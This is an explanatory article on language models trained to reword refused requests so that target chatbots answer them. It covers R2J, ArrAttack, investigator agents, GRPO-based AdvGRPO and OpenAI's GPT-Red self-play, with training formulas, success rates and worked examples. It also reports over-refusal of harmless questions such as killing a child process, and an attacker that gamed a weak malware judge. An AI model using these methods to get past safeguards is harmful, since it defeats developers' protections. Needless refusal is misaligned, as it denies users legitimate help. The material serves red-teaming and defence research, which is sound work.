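# Attacker models trained to rewrite refused requests, and how far their attacks transfer

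## What is a rewriting attack, and why can rewording change a refusal?

A rewriting attack is an attempt to get a language model to answer a request it has refused by rewording the request. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and their developers train them to refuse requests for, say, malware or help with fraud. Practitioners call any method of getting past those safeguards a jailbreak. A rewrite is among the plainest kinds, a fluent sentence with no strange symbols or cover story. People can write one by hand, but researchers have also trained language models to write them. Much of the interest in the subject comes from the claim that a model trained to attack one chatbot will also succeed against others.

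Refusing is itself a trained habit. A language model first learns to predict text from a huge body of writing. Developers then fine-tune it, which means that they train it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples and so adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its output. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, describe a common recipe for refusals. The examples pair harmful requests with refusals and harmless requests with ordinary answers, and training minimises a weighted sum of the model's errors on each:

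loss = α × (error on harmful requests) + (1 − α) × (error on harmless requests)

A higher α makes the model more resistant to attacks but less reliable at everything else. Training gives the model examples but no definition of harm, so anything that recurs in the harmful ones can become a cue for refusing, including innocent phrases. For example, a request for help with a fake testimonial video also contains "can you help me" and "create a video".

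An over-cautious model can refuse a harmless question because of its wording. On Linux, a program that another program has started is called a "child process", and the standard command for ending one is "kill". Suppose a user asks the model how to kill a child process, and it replies that it cannot help with harming children. The user then asks how to stop a subprocess that a program has launched, and the model gives the command, which also answers the first question.

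That exchange is invented, but real ones are similar. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reproduces a reply in which an early chat model declined to help "harm or destroy Linux processes or any other living being". Such refusals have since become less prominent, according to the same book, but they still occur. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), a study of safety tuning, includes a refusal to explain how to kill a Python process among its sample outputs. In one of the set-ups compared in *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026), the model Qwen3 refused to explain how to kill someone in the video game Call of Duty.

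Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *XSTest*, had found Meta's Llama 2 refusing that question three years earlier. They attributed such failures to "lexical overfitting", an oversensitivity to certain words regardless of their meaning in the sentence. This was a plausible explanation of the replies, but they could not check it against the training data, which Meta had not published.

Xue and colleagues later tested the idea more directly. They took harmful requests from a fine-tuning set, used another model to remove the harmful part, and gave the harmless remainders to a model before and after refusal training. Before training, the model refused about 4% of the remainders. After training on refusals alone (α = 1), it refused all of them, and with α = 0.2 it still refused 71%. Lightly paraphrasing the remainders left the refusal rate at 71%. The loosest paraphrase lowered it to 45%, but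 that version also dropped objects and events from the request, which changed its meaning. Researchers call this change intent drift. It is a problem throughout research on rewriting attacks, since a target model may answer a rewrite only because the rewrite asks for something milder.

Rewording alone may achieve little, and much depends on which words change. The best evidence comes from Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita's *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026), a study of eight models with up to 27 billion parameters. The researchers collected harmless prompts that each model refused and replaced one content word in each prompt with a synonym. The refusal rate fell by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model. Replacing a word that their method had marked as inert changed the rate by at most 2 points. In a further test, well-chosen synonyms also raised the answer rate on harmful prompts,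 which makes this a security problem as well as a nuisance for users.

Zhang and colleagues located the sensitive words by looking at the model's internal activations, which an outsider usually cannot do. They also picked 24 words by hand, in six groups, that they expected to make one of the models refuse less, but none of the groups did. Someone without access to the activations therefore has to find the right wording by trial and error, and a program can try a great many wordings.

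The effect also varies with the task. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) found that the phrasing of the instructions strongly affected whether several models refused the harmless task of judging how offensive a text is. Phrasing made little or no difference when the models had to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

### Two ways to get a refusal wrong

A model can refuse a request that it should have answered. This is usually called over-refusal, and *OR-Bench* (2024) adopts the usual definition, which is a refusal to help when a safe and plausible answer exists. A model can also answer a request that it should have refused. Developers have to watch for both errors, because the easiest way to remove either one makes the other worse.

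XSTest compares how models respond to 250 safe questions that sound dangerous and 200 unsafe ones that differ from them by small edits. For example, it pairs "kill a Python process" with "kill a person". Röttger and colleagues labelled every reply by hand. The table shows the share of questions each model refused outright.

| Model (2023) | Safe questions refused | Unsafe questions refused |
|---|---|---|
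| Llama 2, original system prompt | 38% | 99.5% |
| Llama 2, no system prompt | 14% | 97.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.8% | 23.5% |
| Mistral 7B, safety system prompt | 9.6% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 97.5% |

A system prompt is a standing instruction that the operator places before the user's text. Adding a cautious one made Mistral's model much safer, but the model also refused more innocent questions. GPT-4 did well on both counts, so a better model can improve the tradeoff between unsafe answers and needless refusals.

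Developers still face this trade-off. Besides training the chatbot itself, they now often add classifiers, which are separate models that screen requests or replies. Anthropic, which makes Claude, describes setting its classifiers with a "safety margin" around the harmful requests. A wider margin catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless prompts. Anthropic chose a wider margin for its model Claude Fable 5 than it had used before.

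In June 2026 the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 because of a jailbreak that, as Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune, researchers at Amazon had found. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security and had seen Amazon's findings, described the method in a post that Willison (2026) quotes. The researchers gave the model code with known or planted security flaws. It refused to review the code for security issues but agreed to repair it. The researchers then worked by hand, over several steps, to turn the repairs into scripts that test the patches. According to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), Amazon worried that the bypass let the model write "proofs of concept", programs that demonstrate that a flaw is real and that security teams also use.

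Willison and Moussouris consider the original refusal the mistake, much as with the child process, because repairing flaws is what a coding model is for, but the government treated the answer as the mistake. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic called the flaws minor and previously known, and said other public models could find them without a bypass. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that the model was back by July with a new classifier that blocks the technique "in over 99% of cases". People who had seen the same evidence could not agree on whether the second request was for the same thing as the first, and anyone scoring thousands of rewrites has to make that judgment for each one.

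### Attacker, target and judge

Red teaming means testing a system by attacking it. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) describe it as a way to discover, measure and reduce a model's harmful outputs, and they released 38,961 attacks for others to study. Collecting attacks written by people is slow and expensive, so researchers began using other models for parts of the work.

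An automated test of this kind has a target model, whose refusals are being tested, and an attacker model, which writes the text sent to the target. A judge, which may be another model or a simple rule, is used to check the target's answer and determine whether the attack worked. The attacker is "trained" if someone updated its weights for this purpose, and "prompted" if it is an ordinary model following written instructions. The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of requests for which at least one attempt succeeds. It depends on the judge and on the query budget, which is the number of attempts on the target that the tester allows per request.

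Most work on rewriting assumes black-box access, meaning that the attacker can send text to the target model and read its replies, as any customer can, but cannot see its weights or gradients. Gradients show how a small change in the input would change the output.

Rewriting is one of several families of attack. *Rewrite to Jailbreak* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) divides most earlier attacks into two groups. The first wraps the request in an invented scenario, such as a role to play or a document to translate, in which the model follows instructions more readily. The second attaches a string of nonsense characters, which a search program has tuned until the target complies. The best-known versions of this second kind need the target's weights, and filters easily spot the gibberish. A third family spreads the request over a conversation so that no single message looks alarming; *AMT-X*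 (2026) is a recent example. A rewrite stays within one message and changes only the wording, so a filter has little unusual text to detect.

### From invented questions to learned rewriting

Researchers were training one language model to test another before the release of the chatbots that made jailbreaks famous. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) tested a DeepMind chatbot with 280 billion parameters. They had a model generate half a million questions for the chatbot and used a classifier as the judge to pick out offensive replies. About 3.7% of the questions (18,444) drew one. They then fine-tuned the attacker on the questions that had worked and trained it further by reinforcement learning, with the judge's score as the reward. The best version drew an offensive reply more than 40% of the time, but it had become repetitive, with the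 same word in 78% of its questions.

Their attacker could send any prompt, whereas a rewriter has to start from a particular request that the target has refused and keep that request's meaning.

Perez and colleagues also explained why a defender would build an attacker model. A developer can run it before release, at a scale limited only by computing power, and fix the weaknesses it finds before outsiders discover them. The researchers also suggested training the attacker and target together, so that each round of attacks makes the target harder to break. But an outsider can use the same program to attack a commercial model on a large scale, and needs only one success, while the defender must stop every attempt. Attacks that work on one model also often work on another. A developer's advantages are earlier access, knowledge of the model's training, and the power to limit how many queries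 a customer may send.

By 2023 general-purpose models were good enough to act as attackers without special training. In PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), an attacker model sends the target a prompt, reads the reply, revises the prompt and tries again until it succeeds or runs out of attempts. TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning), from the same year, also searches automatically. Huang and colleagues group both with invented-scenario attacks because they mostly search for a setting in which to place the request. Both use prompted attackers, whose weights do not change as they work through requests.

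A later attack used plain rewording, still without training. In *All in How You Ask for It*, Takemoto (2024) had the target model itself rephrase the refused question repeatedly until it answered. On 390 questions that OpenAI's usage policy prohibited, this reached an ASR of 81.0% against GPT-3.5, compared with 72.8% for PAIR. Takemoto also ran a control that many studies leave out, sending each original question up to 25 times with no attack. GPT-3.5 answered 34.4% of them at least once, so a large part of any success rate on such a set may not come from the rewriting.

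Huang and colleagues, at Zhejiang University, started from the observation that people reword a question when a model wrongly refuses it. Their method, Rewrite to Jailbreak or R2J, fine-tunes an attacker over several rounds on its own most successful rewrites. They claimed that rewriting can be learned, so the attacker improves with training instead of searching from scratch each time, and that the skill transfers to datasets and target models not used in training, with only a few queries. They reported that R2J outperformed other methods by over 20% against GPT-3.5 Turbo and the smallest Llama 2 chat model. Neither target was new by 2025, and Llama 2 belongs to the family in which Röttger and colleagues had found the strongest reaction to single words, so a method that changes only words may have worked better there than it would elsewhere.

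## How is a model fine-tuned, round by round, to rewrite refused requests?

R2J's attacker learns from its own best attempts. It starts as Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta. Huang and colleagues leave most of its eight billion weights unchanged and train a small set of added ones, using a technique called LoRA that needs little compute.

The raw material is a set of refused requests. The one behind most of the results is AdvBench, a public collection of 520 harmful instructions. Every request has its own list of attempts, and an attempt consists of a rewrite, the target's answer and a score. An untrained attacker has no attempts to learn from, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 write the first batch. Each round then has four steps:

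1. For every request, the program sorts all attempts so far by score.
2. It takes the five best attempts per request and fine-tunes the attacker to produce those rewrites when given the original request.
3. The newly tuned attacker rewords the three best attempts on each list.
4. The target answers the new rewrites, a judge scores them, and the program adds the results to the lists.

Training ends after 20 rounds. The score in step 4 is the sum of two marks out of 5 that GPT-3.5 gives, one for how harmful the target's answer is and one for how closely the rewrite matches the original request.

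Step 2 always starts from the original Llama 3, so the program discards the previous round's weights and keeps only the lists. A rewrite from round 3 can still be a training example in round 20 if too few later ones have ranked above it. STaR, a 2022 method for teaching models to reason, restarts in the same way. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compares it with methods that keep training the latest model. *CUA-Master* (2026), which trains agents to operate computers, also restarts each round of fine-tuning from the same model, to avoid what it calls "optimization drift".

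The attacker works from different inputs in steps 2 and 3. In training, it learns to rewrite original requests, but it makes new attempts by rewriting earlier rewrites. The wording can therefore drift from the original over several rounds. The similarity mark is the main limit on this drift, because the judge always compares the newest rewrite with the original request.

### What the training rewards

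Step 2 adjusts the attacker's weights to make this sum as large as possible:

sum, over all requests and their best attempts, of log P(rewrite | request)

P(rewrite | request) is the probability that the attacker, given the request, writes exactly that rewrite. Language models write in tokens, which are small pieces of text, so this probability is the product of one probability per token, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The total is largest when the attacker gives a high probability to all the chosen rewrites.

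The target does not appear in the formula. Its answers affect training only through the ranking, so black-box access is enough. The formula also omits the scores, so a rewrite that scored 10 and one that scored 7 count equally if both are in the top five. No term in the sum lowers the probability of a rewrite that failed.

This method, usually called rejection sampling, trains the model to imitate only the examples that pass a filter. Xiong and colleagues write its objective as the same sum. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes it as one of the most widely used but least documented methods of its kind, with no settled explanation of why it works so well.

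Training on successes works partly because it raises a lower bound on the attacker's success rate. Suppose one fixed attacker produced all the attempts, and each either succeeded or failed. A new attacker's success rate is then an average over those attempts, with each success weighted by u, the ratio of its probability under the new attacker to its probability under the old one. Since u is never less than 1 + log u, replacing u with 1 + log u gives the lower bound, which rises with the log-probability of the successes. The bound is close only while the two attackers are similar, which is a reason to collect fresh attempts and repeat. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) adds that training on successes alone is stable, because the objective has an upper limit. Pushing down the probability of failures has no such limit and can wreck a model.

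Rejection sampling typically keeps only successful samples, but R2J's published algorithm keeps the five highest-scoring rewrites of each request, however low they score. If the target has refused every rewrite of a request, the attacker still trains on five of those failed rewrites.

The usual filter has a different fault, which is that it keeps too few hard examples. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, found this when training a model on counting problems. Easy, medium and hard problems were about equally common, but only 595 of the 7,961 correct answers that passed the filter came from the hard ones. R2J's fixed quota gives hard requests the same weight as easy ones, but it also lets in some bad examples.

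### One round on a harmless request

This invented example uses the refused "child process" question to show how the ranking works. The question is harmless, so the first mark is for how fully the target answers. The table includes the original wording for comparison.

| Text sent to the target | Answered | Similarity | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| How do I stop a subprocess that my program launched? | 5 | 5 | 10 |
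| How do I list the processes running on my computer? | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| How do I kill a child process? (refused) | 1 | 5 | 6 |

If the training set has room for two attempts, the program keeps the first two rows, even though the second is a request for something else. Any rewrite that kept the meaning but was refused would also have scored 6 and ranked below the second row.

The attacker now trains on both texts as if they were equally good. If these were the only two it could write, the sum of their log probabilities would be largest if it wrote each half the time, at 2 × log 0.5 = −1.39. An attacker that wrote the faithful version nine times out of ten would score lower, at log 0.9 + log 0.1 = −2.41. The training therefore favours an attacker that goes off topic half the time, so intent drift can enter the weights even when the judge marks every attempt correctly.

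In a real run, the first score is for harm, so a completely innocent rewrite would normally score low. Training instead rewards drift towards a milder or different request whose answer the judge still considers harmful. That judge is shown the rewrite and the answer, and the original request affects only the similarity score.

Requiring a minimum similarity would solve the problem, but multiplying the two marks would not, since the products are 25, 10 and 5 and the order stays the same. *Peer Pressure* (2026), which trains attackers and defenders together, sets such a minimum and gives no reward to a rewrite that leaves the topic. Huang and colleagues count a rewrite with a similarity below 3 as a failure when they report results, but they don't describe a cut-off for the ranking. The attacker would therefore be trained to imitate the rewrite in the second row of the table, even though their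 results would count it as a failure.

It is hard to say how often rewrites drifted from the original request. Once a request has five faithful, successful rewrites, they fill the quota and displace any that drifted. Drift should therefore persist mainly where faithful rewrites keep failing, which is where the target's refusals are strongest. In tests on other targets, similarity averaged above 3.8 out of 5, so most rewrites cannot have strayed far, though a minority may have. One of the paper's examples turns a request for a weapon into a request about a much broader class of products, many of them lawful.

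### Where new wordings come from

Imitation alone would only reproduce the rewrites already on the lists. New wordings come partly from chance, because the attacker picks each token at random according to its probabilities. They also come from rewording earlier rewrites, which lets small changes accumulate. Huang and colleagues add that training on several rewrites of each request keeps the attacker from converging on a single rewrite.

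Even so, training on successes tends to reduce variety. When Xiong and colleagues trained a model only on its correct answers to mathematics problems, it improved quickly at first, but its output soon became less varied, and a reinforcement-learning method that also used wrong answers overtook it. The final gap was small. Their larger model started at an average of 23.6% and reached 52.3% with success-only training, 56.1% with a refined version of that training, and 56.3% with the reinforcement-learning method.

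Chaudhry found a wider gap, and some benefit from working in rounds. A model with 4 billion parameters solved 67.3% of the test problems before training. Fine-tuning it once on its own correct answers left it at 66.9%. Three rounds, each with fresh samples from the latest model, brought it to 70.1%, while reinforcement learning on the same problems reached 77.8%. Both studies could check results against exact answers, but an attacker's rewrites are scored by another model, so the gaps may not be the same size for rewriting.

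R2J's results do not show how much the fine-tuning adds, because Huang and colleagues compared the finished system with other attacks but not with the same loop run on an attacker model that had not been fine-tuned. Twenty rounds of rewording the best attempts so far would probably find some successful wordings even without fine-tuning.

### Softer wording at a modest cost

To see what the attacker had learned, the researchers counted words in the requests before and after rewriting. The language became softer and less direct. Plain questions and words that name an offence outright became less common, while polite and tentative words became more common. Average word length rose from 5.3 to 6.1 letters.

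The counts are weak evidence for Huang and colleagues' view that these shifts are rules the attacker discovered about its targets' weaknesses. The attacker had a fixed instruction throughout that favoured gentle wording, so some of the softening would have appeared without training. A change can also be common in the rewrites without being the one that made the target answer. This distinction is important because replacing an inert word had almost no effect in Zhang and colleagues' synonym experiments.

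Fine-tuning takes little computing time. Each round took an average of 522 seconds on two data-centre GPUs, or about three hours for all 20 rounds, excluding the queries. The attacker makes three new attempts per request in each round, or 60 over the whole run. For AdvBench, that means about 31,000 answers from the target, each of which needs two marks from the judge. R2J's claim to need only a few queries applies to the finished attacker. A company that watches for unusual traffic would have its best chance of noticing the attack during training, unless the attacker's owner trains against a model running on private hardware.

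Llama 3 8B was the only attacker that the researchers tried. They expect other models to work too, but did not test any.

### Filtering for rewrites that survive a defence

R2J selects rewrites that work on an unprotected target, but many systems put a further defence around the model, such as one that paraphrases each prompt before the model reads it. *One Model Transfer to All* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces ArrAttack, an attacker designed for such systems. It adds a second learned model that predicts whether a rewrite will still work against a defence.

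The process began with a search that involved no training. A ready-made paraphrasing model reworded each request, and the program kept the variants that drew a harmful answer and stayed close in meaning to the original. This produced 49,125 successful rewrites of 150 requests against a Llama 2 chat model.

The researchers then tested each rewrite against one defence, SmoothLLM, which makes copies of a prompt with random character changes and follows the majority of the answers. They made 20 altered copies of each rewrite and counted how many still worked. After discarding borderline cases, they had 42,730 rewrites labelled robust or fragile, and they fine-tuned another Llama 2 model to predict the label from the text alone. This took about five GPU hours.

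Li, Liu and colleagues repeated the search on 579 other requests, with the predictor as an extra filter, and fine-tuned a generator on the rewrites that passed. This is the same filtered imitation as in R2J, but once for each target instead of over 20 rounds. They also tested the parts separately. The middle column of the table averages success rates over 12 pairings of three models with four defences.

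| Version | With defences (average) | Llama 2, no defence |
|---|---|---|
| Search with the ready-made paraphraser | 31.3% | 89.8% |
| Search plus predictor | 51.9% | 88.8% |
| Generator trained without the predictor | 42.9% | 88.8% |
| Generator trained with the predictor (ArrAttack) | 58.6% | 93.9% |

Adding the predictor to the search gained about 21 percentage points against defended models, while training a generator without the predictor gained about 12, so the choice of examples mattered more than the fine-tuning. Li, Liu and colleagues attribute the generator's gain to the instruction they gave it, but they did not test an untrained model with that instruction.

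On the undefended Llama 2, the untrained search did as well as a generator trained without the predictor, but the generator takes less effort per request. The search's default settings allow up to about 1,500 attempts per request, whereas the generator had at most 200 on Llama 2 and 50 on the other two models. Training does much of the searching in advance, which machine-learning researchers call amortisation. This is worthwhile for anyone who has many requests to test.

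The predictor's share of the gain may be inflated. Li, Liu and colleagues drew three sets from 780 requests: 150 for the predictor, 579 for the generator and 196 for the final test. They kept the generator's set apart from the other two, which left 201 requests for both, so at least 145 of the 196 test requests must also have been used to train the predictor. The test shows that a filter built on one defence and one model helped against other defences and models, but it is much weaker evidence that the filter works for new requests.

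### Learning from failures as well

Neither design directly uses failed rewrites to fine-tune its attacker. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (Li, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) does use failed attempts to train its attacker model, called an investigator. The investigator starts from a desired answer, or the opening words of one, and writes a prompt to produce it. The prompt can take any form, including role-play, so the investigator is not strictly a rewriter.

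The first stage is supervised fine-tuning on reversed conversations. The researchers collected ordinary prompts, recorded the target's answers, and trained the investigator to predict the prompt from the answer. This stage requires no examples of successful attacks. After it, the investigator writes prompts on the right subject, but they often fail to get the desired answer.

In the second stage the investigator writes several prompts for the same answer. The program compares them in pairs, and the winner is the prompt that makes the desired answer more probable. A method called direct preference optimisation (DPO) then adjusts the weights to increase

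log σ( β × [ log P(winner)/P₀(winner) − log P(loser)/P₀(loser) ] )

where P₀ is the probability before this stage, σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how far the model may move from where it started. The expression grows when the winner becomes more likely relative to the loser. A failed prompt now carries information, as it also does for reinforcement-learning attackers such as those in *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026).

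On 50 AdvBench requests, with Llama 3.1 8B as the target and 25 attempts per request, the investigator succeeded on 42% after the first stage and 98% after the second. Preference training would add less than this to R2J, because R2J already imitates selected attacks, while the first stage here imitates ordinary prompts. Since the first-stage conversations might have contained jailbreaks written by people, the researchers repeated the training with purely synthetic conversations, and the investigator succeeded on all 50 requests.

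Preference training made the prompts more alike. Some investigators learned to do little more than ask the target to repeat the desired text. The third stage therefore repeats the preference training several times and penalises prompts that earlier versions would have written. The later versions were somewhat less successful, at 80% to 88% each, but they found different strategies. Together they matched the 98% success rate with far more variety, which is more useful to a developer who wants to find all of a model's weaknesses.

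In the child process example, a preference method could pair the faithful rewrite, which scored 10, with the off-topic one, which scored 7, and make the off-topic one less likely, whereas R2J makes both more likely. But if the target model had refused every faithful rewrite, each would have scored 6, and the preference method would have trained the attacker to favour the off-topic one. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues had a related problem, because a prompt can make the opening of a compliant answer likely even when nothing harmful follows. They added a judge to the reward to check that the answers were harmful.

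The investigator's reward also requires more access to the target than R2J's does. Comparing two prompts requires the probability that the target assigns to each token of a particular answer. Anyone can compute this for a model with public weights, but not for a chatbot that returns only text. Investigators therefore have to be trained against an open model, and they work against a closed one only if their attacks transfer.

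## What changes when the attacker is trained by reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning trains the attacker on all of its attempts, including the failures. The attacker rewrites a request in several ways, a judge scores the target model's answer to each rewrite, and training uses this score, called a reward, to make the better rewrites more likely and the worse ones less likely. Unlike Li, Chowdhury and colleagues' investigator, this kind of attacker can train directly against a commercial model, because the judge needs only the text of the answer.

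### Comparing each attempt with its group

Several attackers from 2025 and 2026 use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that became popular for teaching models mathematics. The attacker writes a group of rewrites for one request, and each rewrite receives an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely the rewards in the group are spread. Training then adjusts the attacker's weights to increase

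sum, over the whole group, of advantage × log P(rewrite | request)

R2J's objective is the same sum with every advantage set to 1 and the unselected rewrites left out. With reinforcement learning, a rewrite that does worse than the group's average has a negative advantage, so training makes it less likely.

The next table reuses the invented "child process" example and the same scoring, with up to 5 points for the answer and 5 for similarity. The four rewards have a mean of 7.25 and a standard deviation of 1.64.

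| Rewrite | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| How do I stop a subprocess that my program launched? | 10 | +1.68 |
| How do I list the processes running on my computer? | 7 | −0.15 |
| Which command kills a child process? (refused) | 6 | −0.76 |
| How can I kill a process's child? (refused) | 6 | −0.76 |

R2J could have trained on the first two rows equally, but GRPO makes the second slightly less likely.

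Suppose the target refuses four faithful rewrites. Each scores 6, so every reward equals the mean and the standard deviation is zero. The formula then gives 0/0, which programs treat as an advantage of zero. The attacker learns nothing from the group, even though it has found four wordings that do not work. It also learns nothing from a group in which every rewrite succeeds.

Early in training, most groups can be of this kind. If each attempt has an independent 4% chance of success, every attempt fails in 85% of groups of four and 52% of groups of 16. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured this in three training runs with groups of 16. At the start, when about 4% of attacks succeeded, only 39% of the groups contained both a success and a failure. By the end, about 40% of attacks succeeded, and 89% of the groups contained both and so were useful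 for training.

GRPO gives a large advantage to a single success in a group of failures. If the target refuses three faithful rewrites and answers a fourth that is off-topic, the off-topic rewrite gets a reward of 7 and the others get 6, which gives the off-topic rewrite an advantage of +1.73. On the hardest requests, GRPO can therefore encourage intent drift, as preference training can, unless the reward prevents it.

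GRPO usually has two safeguards against reducing the probability of failed attempts too far. Once an update has changed a token's probability by more than a set proportion, often 20%, the program stops rewarding further change in that direction. It also applies a penalty that grows as the attacker's probabilities move away from those of the original model.

### One reward for the answer and another for the rewrite

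*Learning to Attack and Defend*, published by four Microsoft researchers in June 2026, applies GRPO to attackers in a method called AdvGRPO. The attacker receives a request and a description of a general strategy, then writes a prompt. The prompt does not have to be a plain rewording of the request, so many of the attacks belong to the invented-scenario family.

The target during training was OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and the same model also served as the judge. It marks several qualities from 0 to 10, which the program combines into two rewards between 0 and 1:

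answer reward = alignment × (harm + detail) / 200

prompt reward = faithfulness × (strategy + fluency) / 200

"Alignment" here means how well the target's answer serves the original request. Multiplying by alignment gives an irrelevant answer almost no reward, however detailed it is, whereas R2J's harm score does not. The second reward scores the attacker's own text and is multiplied by faithfulness, so an unfaithful prompt also gets almost no reward. This second reward gives the attacker something to learn from even when the target refuses a whole group of prompts. However, the attacker can learn from it only how to write faithful and fluent prompts, and still has to discover which of them work.

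The program computes a separate advantage for each reward, then combines them. If it added the rewards first, the one that varied more would dominate the combined advantage. The invented group below compares the two methods, with the prompt reward weighted half as much as the answer reward, as in AdvGRPO.

| Prompt | Answer reward | Prompt reward | Advantage, rewards added first | Advantage, rewards normalised separately |
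|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works, more faithful | 1 | 0.9 | +1.09 | +1.5 |
| Works, less faithful | 1 | 0.7 | +0.90 | +0.5 |
| Fails, more faithful | 0 | 0.9 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| Fails, less faithful | 0 | 0.7 | −1.09 | −1.5 |

When the program adds the rewards first, the two successful prompts receive almost the same encouragement. With separate normalisation, the more faithful one receives three times as much. (AdvGRPO then rescales the results across the whole batch, which leaves these ratios unchanged.)

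A drawback of separate normalisation is that it also magnifies small differences. Suppose the target refuses three faithful prompts, which each get an answer reward of 0 and a prompt reward of 1. It answers a fourth prompt that has drifted off topic, and the judge gives that prompt 0.2 for each reward. The fourth prompt's combined advantage is 1.73 − 0.87 = +0.87, so training makes the drift more likely. Adding the rewards before normalising would have given it −1.73. The prompt reward therefore reduces the pressure to drift but does not remove it, at least when the judge gives partial credit for a partly relevant answer.

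The researchers tested separate normalisation only in runs that trained a defender alongside the attacker. Over three repetitions, the defenders were safer on average with separate normalisation, but the results varied too much to be conclusive. The researchers did not measure how faithful the attacks were in this test.

### How much the training adds

Unlike R2J's tests, AdvGRPO's also cover the attacker before training, with the same instructions. The table shows success rates for single-message attacks on GPT-4.1. The researchers kept a quarter of the AdvBench requests out of training and used them for these tests, along with requests from HarmBench, a second public collection. A classifier published with HarmBench judged the answers, rather than GPT-4.1 itself.

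| Attacker | Preparation | AdvBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters | None | 23.3% | 33.0% |
| | Refusals removed | 22.5% | 25.5% |
| | AdvGRPO | 79.1% | 79.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | None | 15.8% | 29.0% |
| | AdvGRPO | 72.5% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion parameters, with reasoning | None | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| | AdvGRPO | 79.1% | 71.0% |

Training with AdvGRPO raised the 14-billion-parameter attacker's success rate by 55.8 percentage points on AdvBench and 46.5 on HarmBench. For the largest attacker, training did more than remove any reluctance to write attacks left by the model's earlier safety training. The second row of the table shows a version of that model whose refusals had already been removed by other training, and it did no better than the ordinary model. Four other models without refusals did even worse, with success rates between 2.5%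 and 14.1%, so willingness to attack is evidently a small part of the skill.

Self-censorship did affect the reasoning model, which generates written reasoning before it answers. At first, this reasoning often identified the task as adversarial, and the model censored itself. The researchers added a third reward for reasoning that stayed short and committed to the task, and the self-censorship faded after about ten training steps.

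The same method can train an attacker to hold a conversation. Each message then gets its own reward, and the attacker reads the target's reply before writing the next one. In conversations of up to five turns, the 14-billion-parameter attacker succeeded on 90.0% of AdvBench requests and 91.0% of HarmBench requests. The untrained model already succeeded on about 60%, so training added less than it did for single messages. The attackers also worked on models they had not been trained against.

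The tests do not compare the trained attacker with an untrained one given as many queries as the training used. The untrained attacker might close some of the gap by searching, as ArrAttack's untrained paraphraser did on an undefended Llama 2.

### Training against opponents that also learn

Once an attacker succeeds nearly every time against a fixed target, most groups of attempts contain only successes, and it learns nothing from those groups. In self-play, the target (then called the defender) is trained too, so each side has something new to learn whenever the other improves.

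The largest published example is GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) reports that training it used about as much computing power as the reinforcement-learning stage of OpenAI's recent GPT-5 models. GPT-Red mainly carries out prompt injection attacks, in which someone hides instructions in material, such as a web page or an email, that an AI agent reads while working for another person. The agent should ignore the hidden text and finish its job. In a rewriting attack, by contrast, the user is the attacker and the target can refuse the request.

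Each round of self-play starts with a task for the defender, a goal for the attacker and a place to insert the attack. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, reads the result and revises. Only its final submission counts. The program checks that this submission follows the rules, for example that it changes only text an outsider could control, and gives a reward of zero if it does not. It then inserts the attack, lets the defender continue and updates both models.

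The attacker earns a reward when it achieves its goal. The defender earns one only when it both resists the attack and completes the original task, so a defender that stops work whenever something looks suspicious will block attacks but earn nothing.

In a smaller controlled run, Wallace and colleagues tested attackers from different stages of training against defenders from different stages. Later attackers were better against almost all the defenders, including the early ones, so they could still exploit old weaknesses after learning to exploit new ones. The researchers also trained an attacker alone. They describe it as strong against the defender it had trained with and weaker against others, but they give no figures for that comparison.

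Self-play can also stall if one side is much stronger at the start. When AdvGRPO started both models from scratch, the defender soon dominated, because deflecting clumsy attacks is easier than inventing good ones. The attacker then had almost no successes to learn from. AdvGRPO solved this by first training the attacker against a fixed target, then alternating between the two models, ten steps each.

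### Successes that should not count

An attacker trained by reinforcement learning will exploit any gap between what the judge measures and what the researchers want. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026) describes an early experiment at NVIDIA that rewarded an attacker for making its target write malware, using a detector that only checked whether the reply contained code. The attacker learned to make vague requests for a script, which the target could satisfy with something harmless.

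Padmakumar and colleagues then trained the attacker on many kinds of goal at once, with a judge that answered five questions written for each goal. A successful attack earned 1.0, a failed one 0.0, and badly formatted output −0.2. They found no significant exploitation of the reward in this version. The attacker's success rate on the kinds of goal used in training rose from 34% to 85%, but the judge that measured this used the same sets of questions as in training.

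GPT-Red's training includes some refusal tests, in which the attacker steers a conversation towards help that OpenAI's policies forbid. The reward depends on how close the answer comes to the most harmful one possible. Two filters reject attacks that would otherwise earn this reward too easily.

One filter rejects an attack that already contains the disallowed content and asks only for a superficial change, such as a translation. For the child process question, for example, a prompt could include the command for ending the process and ask the target to translate the surrounding sentence into French. A judge would find the command in the reply, but the user would have learned nothing new. AdvGRPO similarly sets the prompt reward to zero when the formatting suggests that the attacker has answered the request itself.

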